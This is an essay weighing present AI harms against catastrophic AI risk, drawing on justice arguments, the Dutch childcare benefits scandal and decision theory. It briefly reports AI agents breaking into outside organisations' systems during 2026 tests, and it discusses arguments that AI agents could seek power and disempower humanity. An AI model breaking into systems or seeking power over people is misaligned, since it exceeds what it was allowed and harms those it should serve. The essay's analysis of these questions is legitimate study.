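# Reasons to put present AI harms first that do not rest on doubting what AI can do

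## The dispute over which AI harms come first

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people, and many researchers think more capable AI could do far more harm. Researchers, campaigners and governments disagree about which problem should get more of their effort.

A *present harm* is a harm that AI systems are causing people now. In *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote that researchers should investigate questions such as whether software that predicts crime from historical data leads police to overpolice marginalised communities, and why low-income loan applicants so often never learn why they were refused. Other present harms include deepfakes, invasions of privacy and AI systems' energy use. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. *Existential risk* is the extreme case, in which the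 outcome is human extinction or something as final.

The *priority claim* is the view that the next unit of money, attention, research or law-making should go to present harms rather than to catastrophic risk. The claim only ranks the two, so people who accept or reject it can still fear a catastrophe and want biased software fixed. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026) that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but complained that this worry was crowding out attention to jobs, schools and health care. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, ranks the two the other way. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes him as calling machines much smarter than humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination,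 though these "need to be confronted urgently".

The total importance of a problem does not settle where the next unit of effort should go. A foundation might believe that an AI catastrophe would be the worst possible outcome and still pay for audits of lending software, if it thought its money would change more there. A legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose which problem to address now, however serious its members think the one left for next year is.

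### From 2016 to the autumn of 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out many of the basic arguments for catastrophic risk. Two years later Crawford and Calo, who had helped to organise a series of White House workshops on AI, objected in the journal *Nature* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the systems already in use in hospitals and courtrooms. They pointed out that nobody had an agreed method for measuring how those systems affected people over time.

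In another exchange that autumn, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, and cited a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not rely on it coming soon. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) looked back at this exchange and concluded that the two sides really disagreed about how important work on the risk was at the time, and how tractable, meaning how much of the problem a given amount of extra effort would solve. If Prunkl and Whittlestone are right, people were already arguing about dates in 2016 when their actual disagreement was about priorities.

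By then two research communities were forming. *AI ethics* works mostly on present harms and *AI safety* mostly on existential risk, though plenty of work falls between them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joked in November 2022 that the two "despise each other". The quarrel became public in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and over 30,000 people signed it. As Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024), other researchers trying to reduce AI's risks to society criticised the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers and passing over harms the industry was already causing. In May the Center for AI Safety released a statement on the risk of extinction, which Hinton and more than 500 others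 signed. *Nature* then ran an editorial with the words "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" in its title.

Häggström expected each community to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics and that people in AI safety seldom objected to ethicists' work. He says his own sympathies are with AI safety, so his account of the tone deserves some caution. But the imbalance makes sense if complaints come from the side that feels short of attention.

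In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. That summer several companies also disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. In early September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that this figure was broadly in line with earlier ones. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the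 typical respondent gave 5% to extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. The 2026 warning differed in that it also came from people still employed at the company.

The replies that autumn rested on different reasons. Timnit Gebru, a critic of the AI industry, said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that company leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent to escape regulation. In October the science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story the industry had imposed on everyone else, and said people should object to the framing rather than to anyone's probabilities. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others. That fear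 does not depend on doubting what AI can do, and more powerful AI would make it worse. Mollick did not doubt AI's abilities either, and called it "a superhuman researcher" in the same interview in which he complained about doom.

The dispute also did not follow party lines. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), published in the left-wing American magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle argued that the summer's break-ins justified fear and aggressive regulation. Ten days later, Branko Marcetic argued in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* that the destruction that deserved attention had already arrived.

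### Capability scepticism and the AI of December 2026

*Capability scepticism* is the view that AI systems lack, and will not soon gain, the abilities that a catastrophe would require. It makes the claim that present harms come first very easy to defend. If the chance of a catastrophe is close to zero, then spending money to prevent one achieves almost nothing, and nobody has to weigh present victims against future ones. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the industry, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and Häggström, who thinks the risk is real, concedes that if she were right there would be a strong case for moving resources away from it. Like-minded critics called language models "spicy autocorrect" or, after a well-known 2021 paper, "stochastic parrots". This defence is weak because it depends on a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

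On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and confirmed it the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Nolan, OpenAI had begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than any it had released by then.

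Being able to write a proof is far from being able to cause a catastrophe. A computer can check each line of a proof, but an AI system that took control from people would have to plan and deceive without such checks. Sceptics can therefore still argue about which abilities matter. But it has become very hard to maintain that these systems only rearrange what people have already written, and sceptics who relied on that idea to argue that present harms come first need another argument.

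Doubts about AI's abilities can also be a reason to worry about present harms. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerated claims have pushed AI into war and health care before it was ready. When a hospital trusts an unreliable system, the system's errors hurt patients. Someone can be right that the system is unreliable and causing harm now, yet quite wrong about what AI will be able to do in five years.

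### Four dimensions behind "near-term" and "long-term"

For years people described the dispute as one between "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Those labels became less accurate as forecasts of transformative AI shortened. In 2020 the most careful forecast had a median about three decades away. By 2024, Häggström writes, estimates often put it less than ten years away, and he proposed dropping the terms. Prunkl and Whittlestone objected instead that the two labels conflated four separate choices about what to study.

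Each of these four choices is a matter of degree. *Capabilities* is whether to focus on today's AI systems or much more advanced ones. *Impacts* is whether to focus on effects that society feels immediately or effects much further off. *Certainty* is whether to focus on fairly well-understood problems or speculative ones. *Extremity* is whether to look at effects of every size or concentrate on the very largest.

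AI capabilities that already exist can have long-term impacts. Ordinary biased software, for example, might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone focused most of their own research roughly on such long-term impacts of present capabilities, because they thought others had neglected them.

Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity as motives that lead researchers to one topic or another. The two motives conflict, because working on the largest possible effects may mean accepting speculative questions, while well-understood problems tend to be smaller. They suggest that this tension is perhaps a central cause of the split between the communities. To illustrate the certainty motive, they quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and asked how anyone could work productively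 on that problem when nobody had set foot there. They read this as doubt that the work would achieve anything, which is different from doubting that advanced AI will arrive.

Prunkl and Whittlestone write that someone who believes we should give priority to helping the worst off in society will probably choose to work on AI and social justice "regardless of their position on the certainty/extremity tension". Such a person could expect superhuman AI next year and still make the same choice. An argument for putting present harms first only because they are more certain would steadily weaken as AI progresses, since dangers become less speculative as the systems that might cause them get built.

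This one-sentence statement from 2020 is an early example of a reason to put present harms first that does not depend on doubting what AI can do. It predicts what such a person will do without arguing that she would be right, and she would have to answer the objection that a catastrophe would kill the worst off too. Four years later, Bristow and colleagues reached a similar view. They say that researchers on the ethics side tend to hold prioritarian or egalitarian values, which favour helping those with the heaviest burdens, while those on the safety side mainly hold utilitarian values, which favour the interests of the greatest number. In their view, the two groups differ in this "independently of the probability" they give to catastrophe. But they also call the likelihood of uncontrollable AI "arguably one of the root differences" between the camps. On their account, then, the camps differ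 in both values and forecasts, and often the same people differ in both.

### Two senses of independence

A *ground* is a reason someone offers for the priority claim. It can be independent of capability scepticism in a weak or a strong sense.

In the weak sense, an argument for putting present harms first does not rest on doubting what AI can do if none of its premises is that AI is feeble or will stay so. One example is the argument that regulators know how to audit lending software but have no idea how to control a superhuman system that nobody has built. It includes no claim about whether such a system is coming. But it depends on a gap in knowledge that may narrow as more advanced systems appear and researchers can experiment on them, so it can still lose strength as AI improves.

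In the strong sense, a reason to put present harms first does not weaken however capable AI is or becomes. Only such a reason is *capability-independent*. Suppose the police have jailed a man because face-recognition software mistook him for someone else. Whatever they owe him, they will owe him just as much after a more capable model comes out.

Some arguments pass the weak test easily but are harder to place on the strong one. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* objects to letting private companies hold so much power over the human future, "whether or not" AI leads to extinction. More capable AI would presumably strengthen that objection. It is less clear that the objection would then favour work on present harms, because it applies equally to a company that risks everyone's life without asking them.

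A reason to put present harms first can be outweighed even if it does not depend on doubting what AI can do. For example, someone might give help to present victims three times the usual weight because they are so badly off, and then raise her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from one in a thousand to one in ten. The expected loss from catastrophe would be a hundred times larger, but the weight she gives present victims would be unchanged. Unless her reason forbids that kind of weighing altogether, she may have to change her mind about where the next unit of resources should go.

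Five arguments for putting present AI harms first do not depend on AI being weak. The argument from justice is that present harms fall mostly on people who are already badly off or have been wronged by others, and that these people have the first claim to help. The argument from certainty is that documented harm should count for more than forecast harm. The argument from identifiable victims is that we owe more to particular people we know to be in trouble than to people nobody can identify in advance. The argument from tractability is that additional effort will solve more of a problem that people already understand and have the tools to address. The argument from democratic legitimacy is that the people who live with AI should have a fair say in which of its dangers come first, so a small circle of researchers, donors and companies has no standing to decide for them.

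## The argument from justice

The pause letter of March 2023 cited the "stochastic parrots" paper in its support, but Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected. Their formal reply came on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real media. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds", in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They blamed present harms on the people and companies that deploy automated systems, and pointed to exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few hands.

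The word "imagined" expresses scepticism about what AI can do, but a separate remark by Mitchell does not. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The people without that privilege might deserve to come first because they are badly off, because someone has wronged them, or because AI is making an unjust society harder to change. Critics of the industry often give all these reasons together, but each depends on different premises and places obligations on different people.

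### Priority to the worst off

*Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who gave the view its best-known statement in a 1991 lecture, distinguished it from a belief in equality. A prioritarian objects to how badly off the poor are, not to the gap between rich and poor as such, and would object just as much if nobody richer existed.

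Suppose *welfare* is a number that measures how well a person's life is going, and a person at welfare *w* adds √*w* to the value of an outcome. The square root rises more slowly as *w* grows. Its slope, 1/(2√*w*), is 1/4 at welfare 4 and 1/20 at welfare 100, so a very small benefit to someone at welfare 4 counts five times as much as the same benefit to someone at welfare 100.

Large losses widen the difference. If someone at level 4 loses three units, she falls to level 1 and the outcome loses one unit of value (√4 − √1). If someone at level 100 loses three units, the outcome loses about 0.15, less than a sixth as much.

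The square root is only one possible choice. A logarithm raises the factor from five to 25, and steeper curves raise it further, but it remains finite. With the square root, for example, six small benefits at level 100 outweigh one of the same size at level 4. A prioritarian who made the weight infinite would have to help the worst-off person first, however little that person gained and however much everyone else lost. Few people accept that, since it could mean leaving a million people blind to spare one worse-off person a headache.

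This reasoning supports the priority claim only if present AI harms fall mainly on people who are badly off. There is some evidence that they do. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini later told Congress that automated systems often further marginalise already marginalised communities. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), a paper in a medical ethics journal, points to a preliminary study in which the language model GPT-4 recommended different treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. It also notes that the average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people lacked internet access, produced no digital data, so developers may never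 notice when a system fails such people.

However, not all the harms that Jecker and colleagues list fit this argument. One example is a lawyer whom an American court fined $5,000 for filing a brief full of precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Another is an artist who loses work to a machine. Some artists are poor, but a prioritarian has no special reason to put the lawyer first.

The argument also applies to causes outside AI. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who criticised *effective altruism*, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with the resources available. She asked why its members would "invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". But a donor who wants to audit hiring software in London faces a similar question, because families at risk of malaria are usually much worse off than people applying for office jobs.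 Priority to the worst off may well favour some present harms over catastrophic risk once a donor has decided to spend her money on AI, but it gives her little reason to choose AI in the first place.

### The duty to stop and repair

Corrective justice requires a wrongdoer to stop wronging his victim and to repair the damage as far as he can. The victim need not be poor. If the police jailed a man because of a face-recognition error, they would owe him the same apology and compensation whether he was a banker or a cleaner.

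Suppose a factory owner has poisoned a village's well. When the villagers ask him to clean it up, he answers that he is spending the money on a children's hospital, which will save more lives. He may be right about that, but the villagers have a claim on his money that the hospital's future patients lack, because he poisoned their well. Until he has paid them, part of what he gives the hospital is arguably not his to give. Repair should therefore come before other good works, and an AI company cannot answer the people its products have harmed by describing its research on superintelligence.

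In a 2023 book excerpt, reproduced in part as AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, Buolamwini wrote that companies that claim to fear existential risk could show they mean it by not releasing the tools they say could end humanity. She objected to using hypothetical harms to play down existing ones, because this diverts money and legislators' attention. She did not oppose preventing "fatal AI systems", and suggested that governments ban lethal autonomous weapons.

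The duty to repair has limits, even for the wrongdoer. A man on his way to pay for a neighbour's window that he broke should still stop to pull a child out of a canal. And if imposing a risk of catastrophe on people wrongs them, those who impose it have a duty to stop that too. But the duty to repair usually takes priority over other good causes, because a wrongdoer cannot cancel what he owes one person by benefiting somebody else more.

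### Injustice that grows with delay

Many AI harms have no single culprit. Suppose a developer trains a tenant-screening program on court eviction records from a city where black families have long been poorer than white ones, and a landlord buys the program. The courts, the developer and the landlord may all have followed the rules, and a family still cannot rent a home. Philosophers call it *structural injustice* when ordinary institutions, working normally, keep some groups at a disadvantage.

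Buolamwini's excerpt borrows the term "structural violence" from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who used it for the harm people suffer when social structures stop them from meeting their basic needs. She calls the AI version being "excoded", as when a hospital's triage system leaves a patient without care or a screening program rejects a job applicant before anyone has read her résumé. Buolamwini argues that such refusals leave "generational scars". AI can also harm people directly. *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Werdmuller, 2023) quotes her opening lines, in which she says that AI does not need superintelligence to kill and mentions self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians.

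On this view, waiting makes the injustice worse. A family that loses its home may also lose a job, and its credit score then falls, so the next automated check is more likely to reject it. Companies that profit from such systems can use the profits to resist regulation. If the cost of putting something right grows by 7% a year, it nearly doubles in ten years. A legislature that put off dealing with biased software until it had dealt with superintelligence would then face a larger problem.

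In a companion post, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), Jecker and colleagues say that an ethical critique of AI should start with the power of the largest technology companies. They want to work with "people left behind" instead of looking to the distant future.

All this depends on the harm growing, and some harms don't. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, a competitor may lend to them within a month, and the damage ends there. Jecker and colleagues give many examples of bias and exclusion but do not measure whether delay makes them worse. They also don't claim that present harms should come first. They argue that existential risk diverts attention from immediate threats, but conclude that people should take it seriously "alongside other urgent ethics concerns". The title of their 2024 follow-up, *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)*, is blunter.

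### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2005 the Netherlands introduced a childcare benefit, run by the tax authority. The state reimbursed up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income families and about a third for high-income ones. It paid in advance and calculated the exact entitlement afterwards, so a family might have to repay some of the money. From 2011 the government, worried about fraud, enforced the rules more and more harshly.

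Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the software that the tax authority adopted in 2013. This "risk classification model" scored applications and renewals by how likely they were to be inaccurate. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens received higher scores. When the model selected a family, the authority suspended its payments and a civil servant investigated, without being able to see what information had produced the score. Parents had to send more evidence that they were entitled to the benefit, but when they asked what was missing or wrong, officials often did not answer.

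The model was also partly self-learning, so it could adjust itself from experience without a programmer changing it. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a "discriminatory loop". If officials look harder at foreigners' files, they will find more mistakes in them. A model that learns from those findings may then score foreigners higher still, which is one way a structural injustice can grow.

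If a parent had forgotten to sign a childcare contract, or had paid her own share of the fees late, the authority could demand back everything it had paid her, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials could label her a fraudster however small the mistake. If she then owed more than €3,000, they assumed without checking that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and she could no longer repay in instalments. The authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to collect as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were true.

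Poorer families often owed more because they had received more. On childcare costs of €20,000, a low-income family could have received €19,200 and a rich family about €6,700. If both had to repay everything, the poorer family would owe nearly three times as much. Amnesty International reports that people with low incomes or an immigrant background suffered disproportionately. Families went bankrupt, lost their homes or broke up. Parents became ill, and some lost custody of their children.

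The discrimination went beyond one model. The tax authority should have deleted its records of people's second nationalities in 2014, but it still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the Dutch privacy regulator called this "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper". Officials also kept a blacklist of possible fraudsters, and WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that staff were told to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of risk.

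Amnesty itself calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. Chermaine Leysner, the mother whose story opens Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022), received her demand for repayment in 2012, a year before the model existed. Harsh rules and hostile officials could ruin families without any software. Officials used the model to help choose which families to investigate, and it selected them partly by nationality.

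Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The scandal became public in 2018. The government resigned over it in January 2021, having already decided to pay each victim at least €30,000. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation.

The total later reached 44,000, but many of them may not have been victims. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported, citing internal documents and seven people closely involved, that at least 20,000 had no claim. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) explains that the government had counted parents as victims if the authority stopped their benefit without first sending a letter giving them a chance to respond. Officials warned that many had received one, but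 their superiors ignored the warnings, reportedly for fear of being accused of treating citizens unfairly again. The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, but said that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, at least €600 million went to the wrong people. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) says that the state will not ask for the money back, and that the mistake contributed to delays in helping the real victims.

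Repair was still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. The foundation that handles many claims for further damages was settling about 300 a month. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that it needed to settle at least 675 a month for the government to make every eligible victim an offer by the end of 2027. The government had also promised to review every case in which a child was taken from home, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) found in September that it would not do so for the time being. In November a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state was liable for the harm suffered by one wronged parent's children, who had brought the case. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, questioned the government about the ruling in parliament on 3 December.

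### Who has to repair the harm

The Dutch state clearly owes these families repair, and no forecast about AI changes that. But the claim that present harms come first applies to anyone deciding where to put more money, attention, research or law-making. A foundation in California that had nothing to do with Dutch benefits does not owe the parents compensation, and neither does a student choosing a thesis topic. They might have other reasons to help, but corrective justice gives them much less reason than it gives the Dutch finance ministry.

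It is harder to say what the argument requires of legislatures. When a private company does the harm, the legislature is not the wrongdoer, but it is responsible for the laws and courts through which victims can make the company pay. That is a good reason to pass a liability law. It is less clear that this law must come before every other, because a legislature also has to protect people from future wrongs. When the state is the wrongdoer, punishing it may do little for the victims. The privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the nationality records. Andre Walter, a data protection expert at the law firm Pinsent Masons, pointed out that the money came from taxpayers and went back into the general budget, which funds the tax authority.

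Some funders may be more closely connected to the injustice than they seem. Jecker and colleagues note that the technology industry heavily finances *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. If a donor made his fortune from a company that exploited workers, those workers may have a claim on part of it before he gives it to anyone else. They would have no such claim on a donor who made her money in shipping.

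The structural argument applies to more people. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young held that everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change them, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. That could include the foundation, the student and anyone who uses the products. But Young left people considerable freedom to decide which injustices to work on, since nobody can work on all of them. Such a responsibility can justify a career spent on biased software, but it is hard to conclude from it that someone who works on catastrophic risk instead has failed in a duty.

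The corrective argument applies most clearly to AI companies. But even if a company owes compensation, it does not follow that the money should come from research on preventing catastrophe, since the company could just as well take it from the budget for its next product.

### Whether future people have claims of justice

Longtermists can also appeal to justice. Toby Ord, a philosopher whom Jecker and colleagues quote at length, argues that neglecting humanity's future "privileges a tiny minority of humans" over the far larger number yet to be born. If it is unjust to ignore people because they are poor or foreign, it may also be unjust to ignore them because they will be born later. Law, Syropoulos and Earp therefore call for a "multigenerational bioethics" in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* (2024).

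Jecker and colleagues answer that people who never exist because AI has wiped out humanity "are not wronged by never having existed". An injustice needs a victim, and someone who is never born cannot be one. They also object to demanding complete impartiality between generations. They find support for some partiality towards people alive now in the African ethic of *ubuntu*, which gives relationships and community a central place, though the same tradition can treat past, present and future generations as one community.

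Their answer is plausible for people who would never be born, since many philosophers accept that failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody. But it does not cover people who will be born whatever happens and who might live under AI systems that nobody can control or correct. It also leaves open whether extinction would be terrible, since an outcome can be very bad without being unjust to the people it prevents from existing.

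Critics of longtermism also rely on the claims of some future people. Buolamwini's "generational scars" will affect children not yet born, and part of the case against delay is that these children will inherit a more unequal society. Anyone who makes that case has to accept that people who will exist can already have claims of justice.

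## The argument from certainty of harm

According to the argument from certainty, a society that cannot tackle every problem should put present AI harms first because there is evidence for them, while catastrophe is conjecture. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, measured how often a program misclassified darker-skinned women in a test. A child who inherits a more unequal city may also have a claim of justice, but nobody can yet say how much AI will have harmed her.

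Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema*. Three of the four work at universities in Montreal and the fourth is a vice president at Google, so they know the technology well. Responding to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, they wrote that their foremost concern was suffering "that we know is possible given existing and soon-to-exist technologies". They argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics have limited time. They added that unknowns multiply faster the further ahead anyone forecasts, until planning around the forecast becomes impractical. They did not want research on existential risk to stop, but they denied that it belonged among the world's top priorities. They also made the separate claim that talk of extinction distracted people.

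Part of the essay does depend on what AI cannot do. Richards and colleagues expected a superintelligence to want to keep humanity alive because AI needs people to supply its electricity and chips. It could do without us only if mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran themselves, and they thought robotics was advancing too slowly for that. They described each step towards such an economy as a "checkpoint" at which people could notice that the risk had become more pressing and intervene. So by their own account, enough progress in AI and robotics would be a reason to change their ranking.

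The essay includes nuclear war among the problems more pressing than extinction by AI, though nobody has ever observed a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed countries. So its rule that effort should follow evidence must allow for harms that have not yet been observed, and its argument must depend on the reasoning behind fears of nuclear war being much better than the reasoning behind fears of AI.

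### Low probabilities and poorly known ones

Richards and colleagues compare AI with an asteroid. A large asteroid could wipe out humanity, but governments spend little on deflecting one because a strike is unlikely and other problems are more urgent. However, astronomers know that a strike is unlikely because they have searched for large asteroids. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and it has since passed that target. Nobody can make a similar count for AI, so the chance of an AI catastrophe is poorly known and may not be low.

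One well-known argument for catastrophe shows why estimates vary so much. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides it into six claims, which Thorstad (2026) lists in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Among them are that people will be able to build powerful AI agents, that some of these agents will seek power over humans, and that this will end with humanity losing control altogether. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If each has a 50% chance, the result is 1.6%. Two people who disagree moderately about each claim therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of nearly seventeen.

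Suppose a donor finds two estimates of a risk, 0.1% and 10%, equally plausible. If she wants to do the most good on average, she should act as if the chance were about 5%, the mean of the two. That mean comes almost entirely from the higher estimate, so her uncertainty gives her no reason to treat the risk as negligible.

Many people do not treat unknown odds this way. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each color, and the mix in the other is unknown. Most people choose the urn with the known mix when offered a prize for drawing a red ball, and they choose it again when the prize is for drawing a black ball. No single estimate of the unknown mix can justify both choices. The first makes sense only if the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is below one half, and the second only if the chance of drawing black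 is too, but the two chances must add up to one. This preference for known odds over unknown ones is called *ambiguity aversion*. Some theorists consider it a mistake, while others think it reasonable to be cautious when one knows less.

Ambiguity aversion can favour work on catastrophe as well as on present harms, even though repairing a lending program resembles a bet on the known urn. Suppose a present harm will kill 2,000 people, and a catastrophe that would kill a million has a chance of somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. A government has the money either to end the present harm or to halve the chance of the catastrophe. Because it is cautious, it assumes the worst plausible probability, 10%. Ending the present harm would then leave 100,000 expected deaths, while halving the chance of catastrophe would leave 52,000, including the 2,000 from the present harm. The government therefore works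 on the catastrophe, much as a cautious homeowner buys fire insurance without knowing the odds of a fire.

The answer changes if the government also doubts that its policy on catastrophe would work. In the worst case, the policy achieves nothing and expected deaths are 102,000, so ending the present harm is the cautious choice. Ambiguity aversion therefore supports the priority claim when people are unsure whether they can reduce the risk, but tends to support the opposite view when they are unsure only how large the risk is.

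The asteroid example also suggests a third use for the money, which is finding out how large a poorly known danger is. Astronomers can be calm about large asteroids because somebody paid them to look before anyone knew how many there were. Such research can be worth the cost even if the danger turns out to be small.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Richards and colleagues also object to what they call an AI version of Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that it is rational to believe in God because any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, is still infinite. The same reasoning would rank extinction above every other problem, however unlikely extinction was, and leave no way to argue against that ranking.

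The difficulty also arises with finite stakes. In one version of *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Nick Bostrom developed, an unarmed mugger promises to use magical powers to save a quintillion (10¹⁸) people in exchange for his victim's wallet. The victim thinks there is a one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) chance that the mugger is telling the truth. At those odds, the offer would save a thousand lives on average, so it seems the victim should hand over the wallet. If the victim becomes more doubtful, the mugger can promise to save more people.

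Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people may treat a small enough probability as zero. Each person can choose a threshold, and his own is about one in two quadrillion. In the 18th century, the Comte de Buffon had already proposed ignoring chances below one in 10,000. He chose that figure because it was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and men of that age did not worry about it.

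In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson argues that refusing every long shot at saving enormous numbers of lives has worse implications than accepting some of them. A 99% chance of saving a great many lives seems better than saving one life for certain, and a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more seems better again. If each trade cuts the probability by 1% of its current value, the probability falls below one in a quadrillion after about 3,440 trades. If every trade was an improvement, this long shot must be better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who denies that has to say either that no number of extra lives can make up for some slight drop in probability, or that a series of improvements can leave things no better. Wilkinson adds that people who refuse the long shot may have to let their choices depend on events they cannot affect, such as how well people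 lived in ancient Egypt.

Deciding what to do about a risk of several per cent doesn't require settling this dispute. A 5% chance, the typical answer in the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, is 500 times Buffon's threshold and a hundred trillion times Monton's. It is also well above the risks that people insure their houses against. At 5%, the argument doesn't need trillions of future people either, since a 5% chance of losing the eight billion alive today is an expected loss of 400 million lives. The comparison with Pascal works against someone who would put even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction before everything else, but it has little force against someone who estimates the chance at one in twenty. A critic would have to show that this estimate is wrong.

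Tiny probabilities can still arise when one person decides what to do. A donation might reduce the chance of catastrophe by only one in a hundred million, which is small enough to ignore under Buffon's threshold but not under Monton's. But if a million donors each made a donation with the same effect, together they would reduce the chance by a full percentage point, so it would be odd if every one of them were right to do nothing. A legislature has even less excuse for ignoring the risk, because a single law might change it by a percentage point.

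Richards and colleagues offered another reason to think extinction was unlikely. They wrote that researchers who found it plausible would want to stop all AI research or put it under controls like those on nuclear weapons. They suspected that most researchers wanted neither, and took this as a sign that those researchers considered extinction a distant prospect. That inference was already doubtful, because people often keep working on things they believe are dangerous, and the letter that AI companies' employees signed in July 2026 weakened it further.

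### Doubts that do not depend on weak AI

A critic can argue that catastrophe is unlikely by attacking the arguments for it directly, as the philosopher Thorstad did in June 2026. He mentions but sets aside the question of whether anyone will soon build AI powerful enough to take control from humanity. He asks instead why a superintelligent agent would want to take control.

A common answer is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it at any cost. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that many AI agents would want power so much that they would permanently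 disempower humanity to get it. He argues that the leading arguments do not show this.

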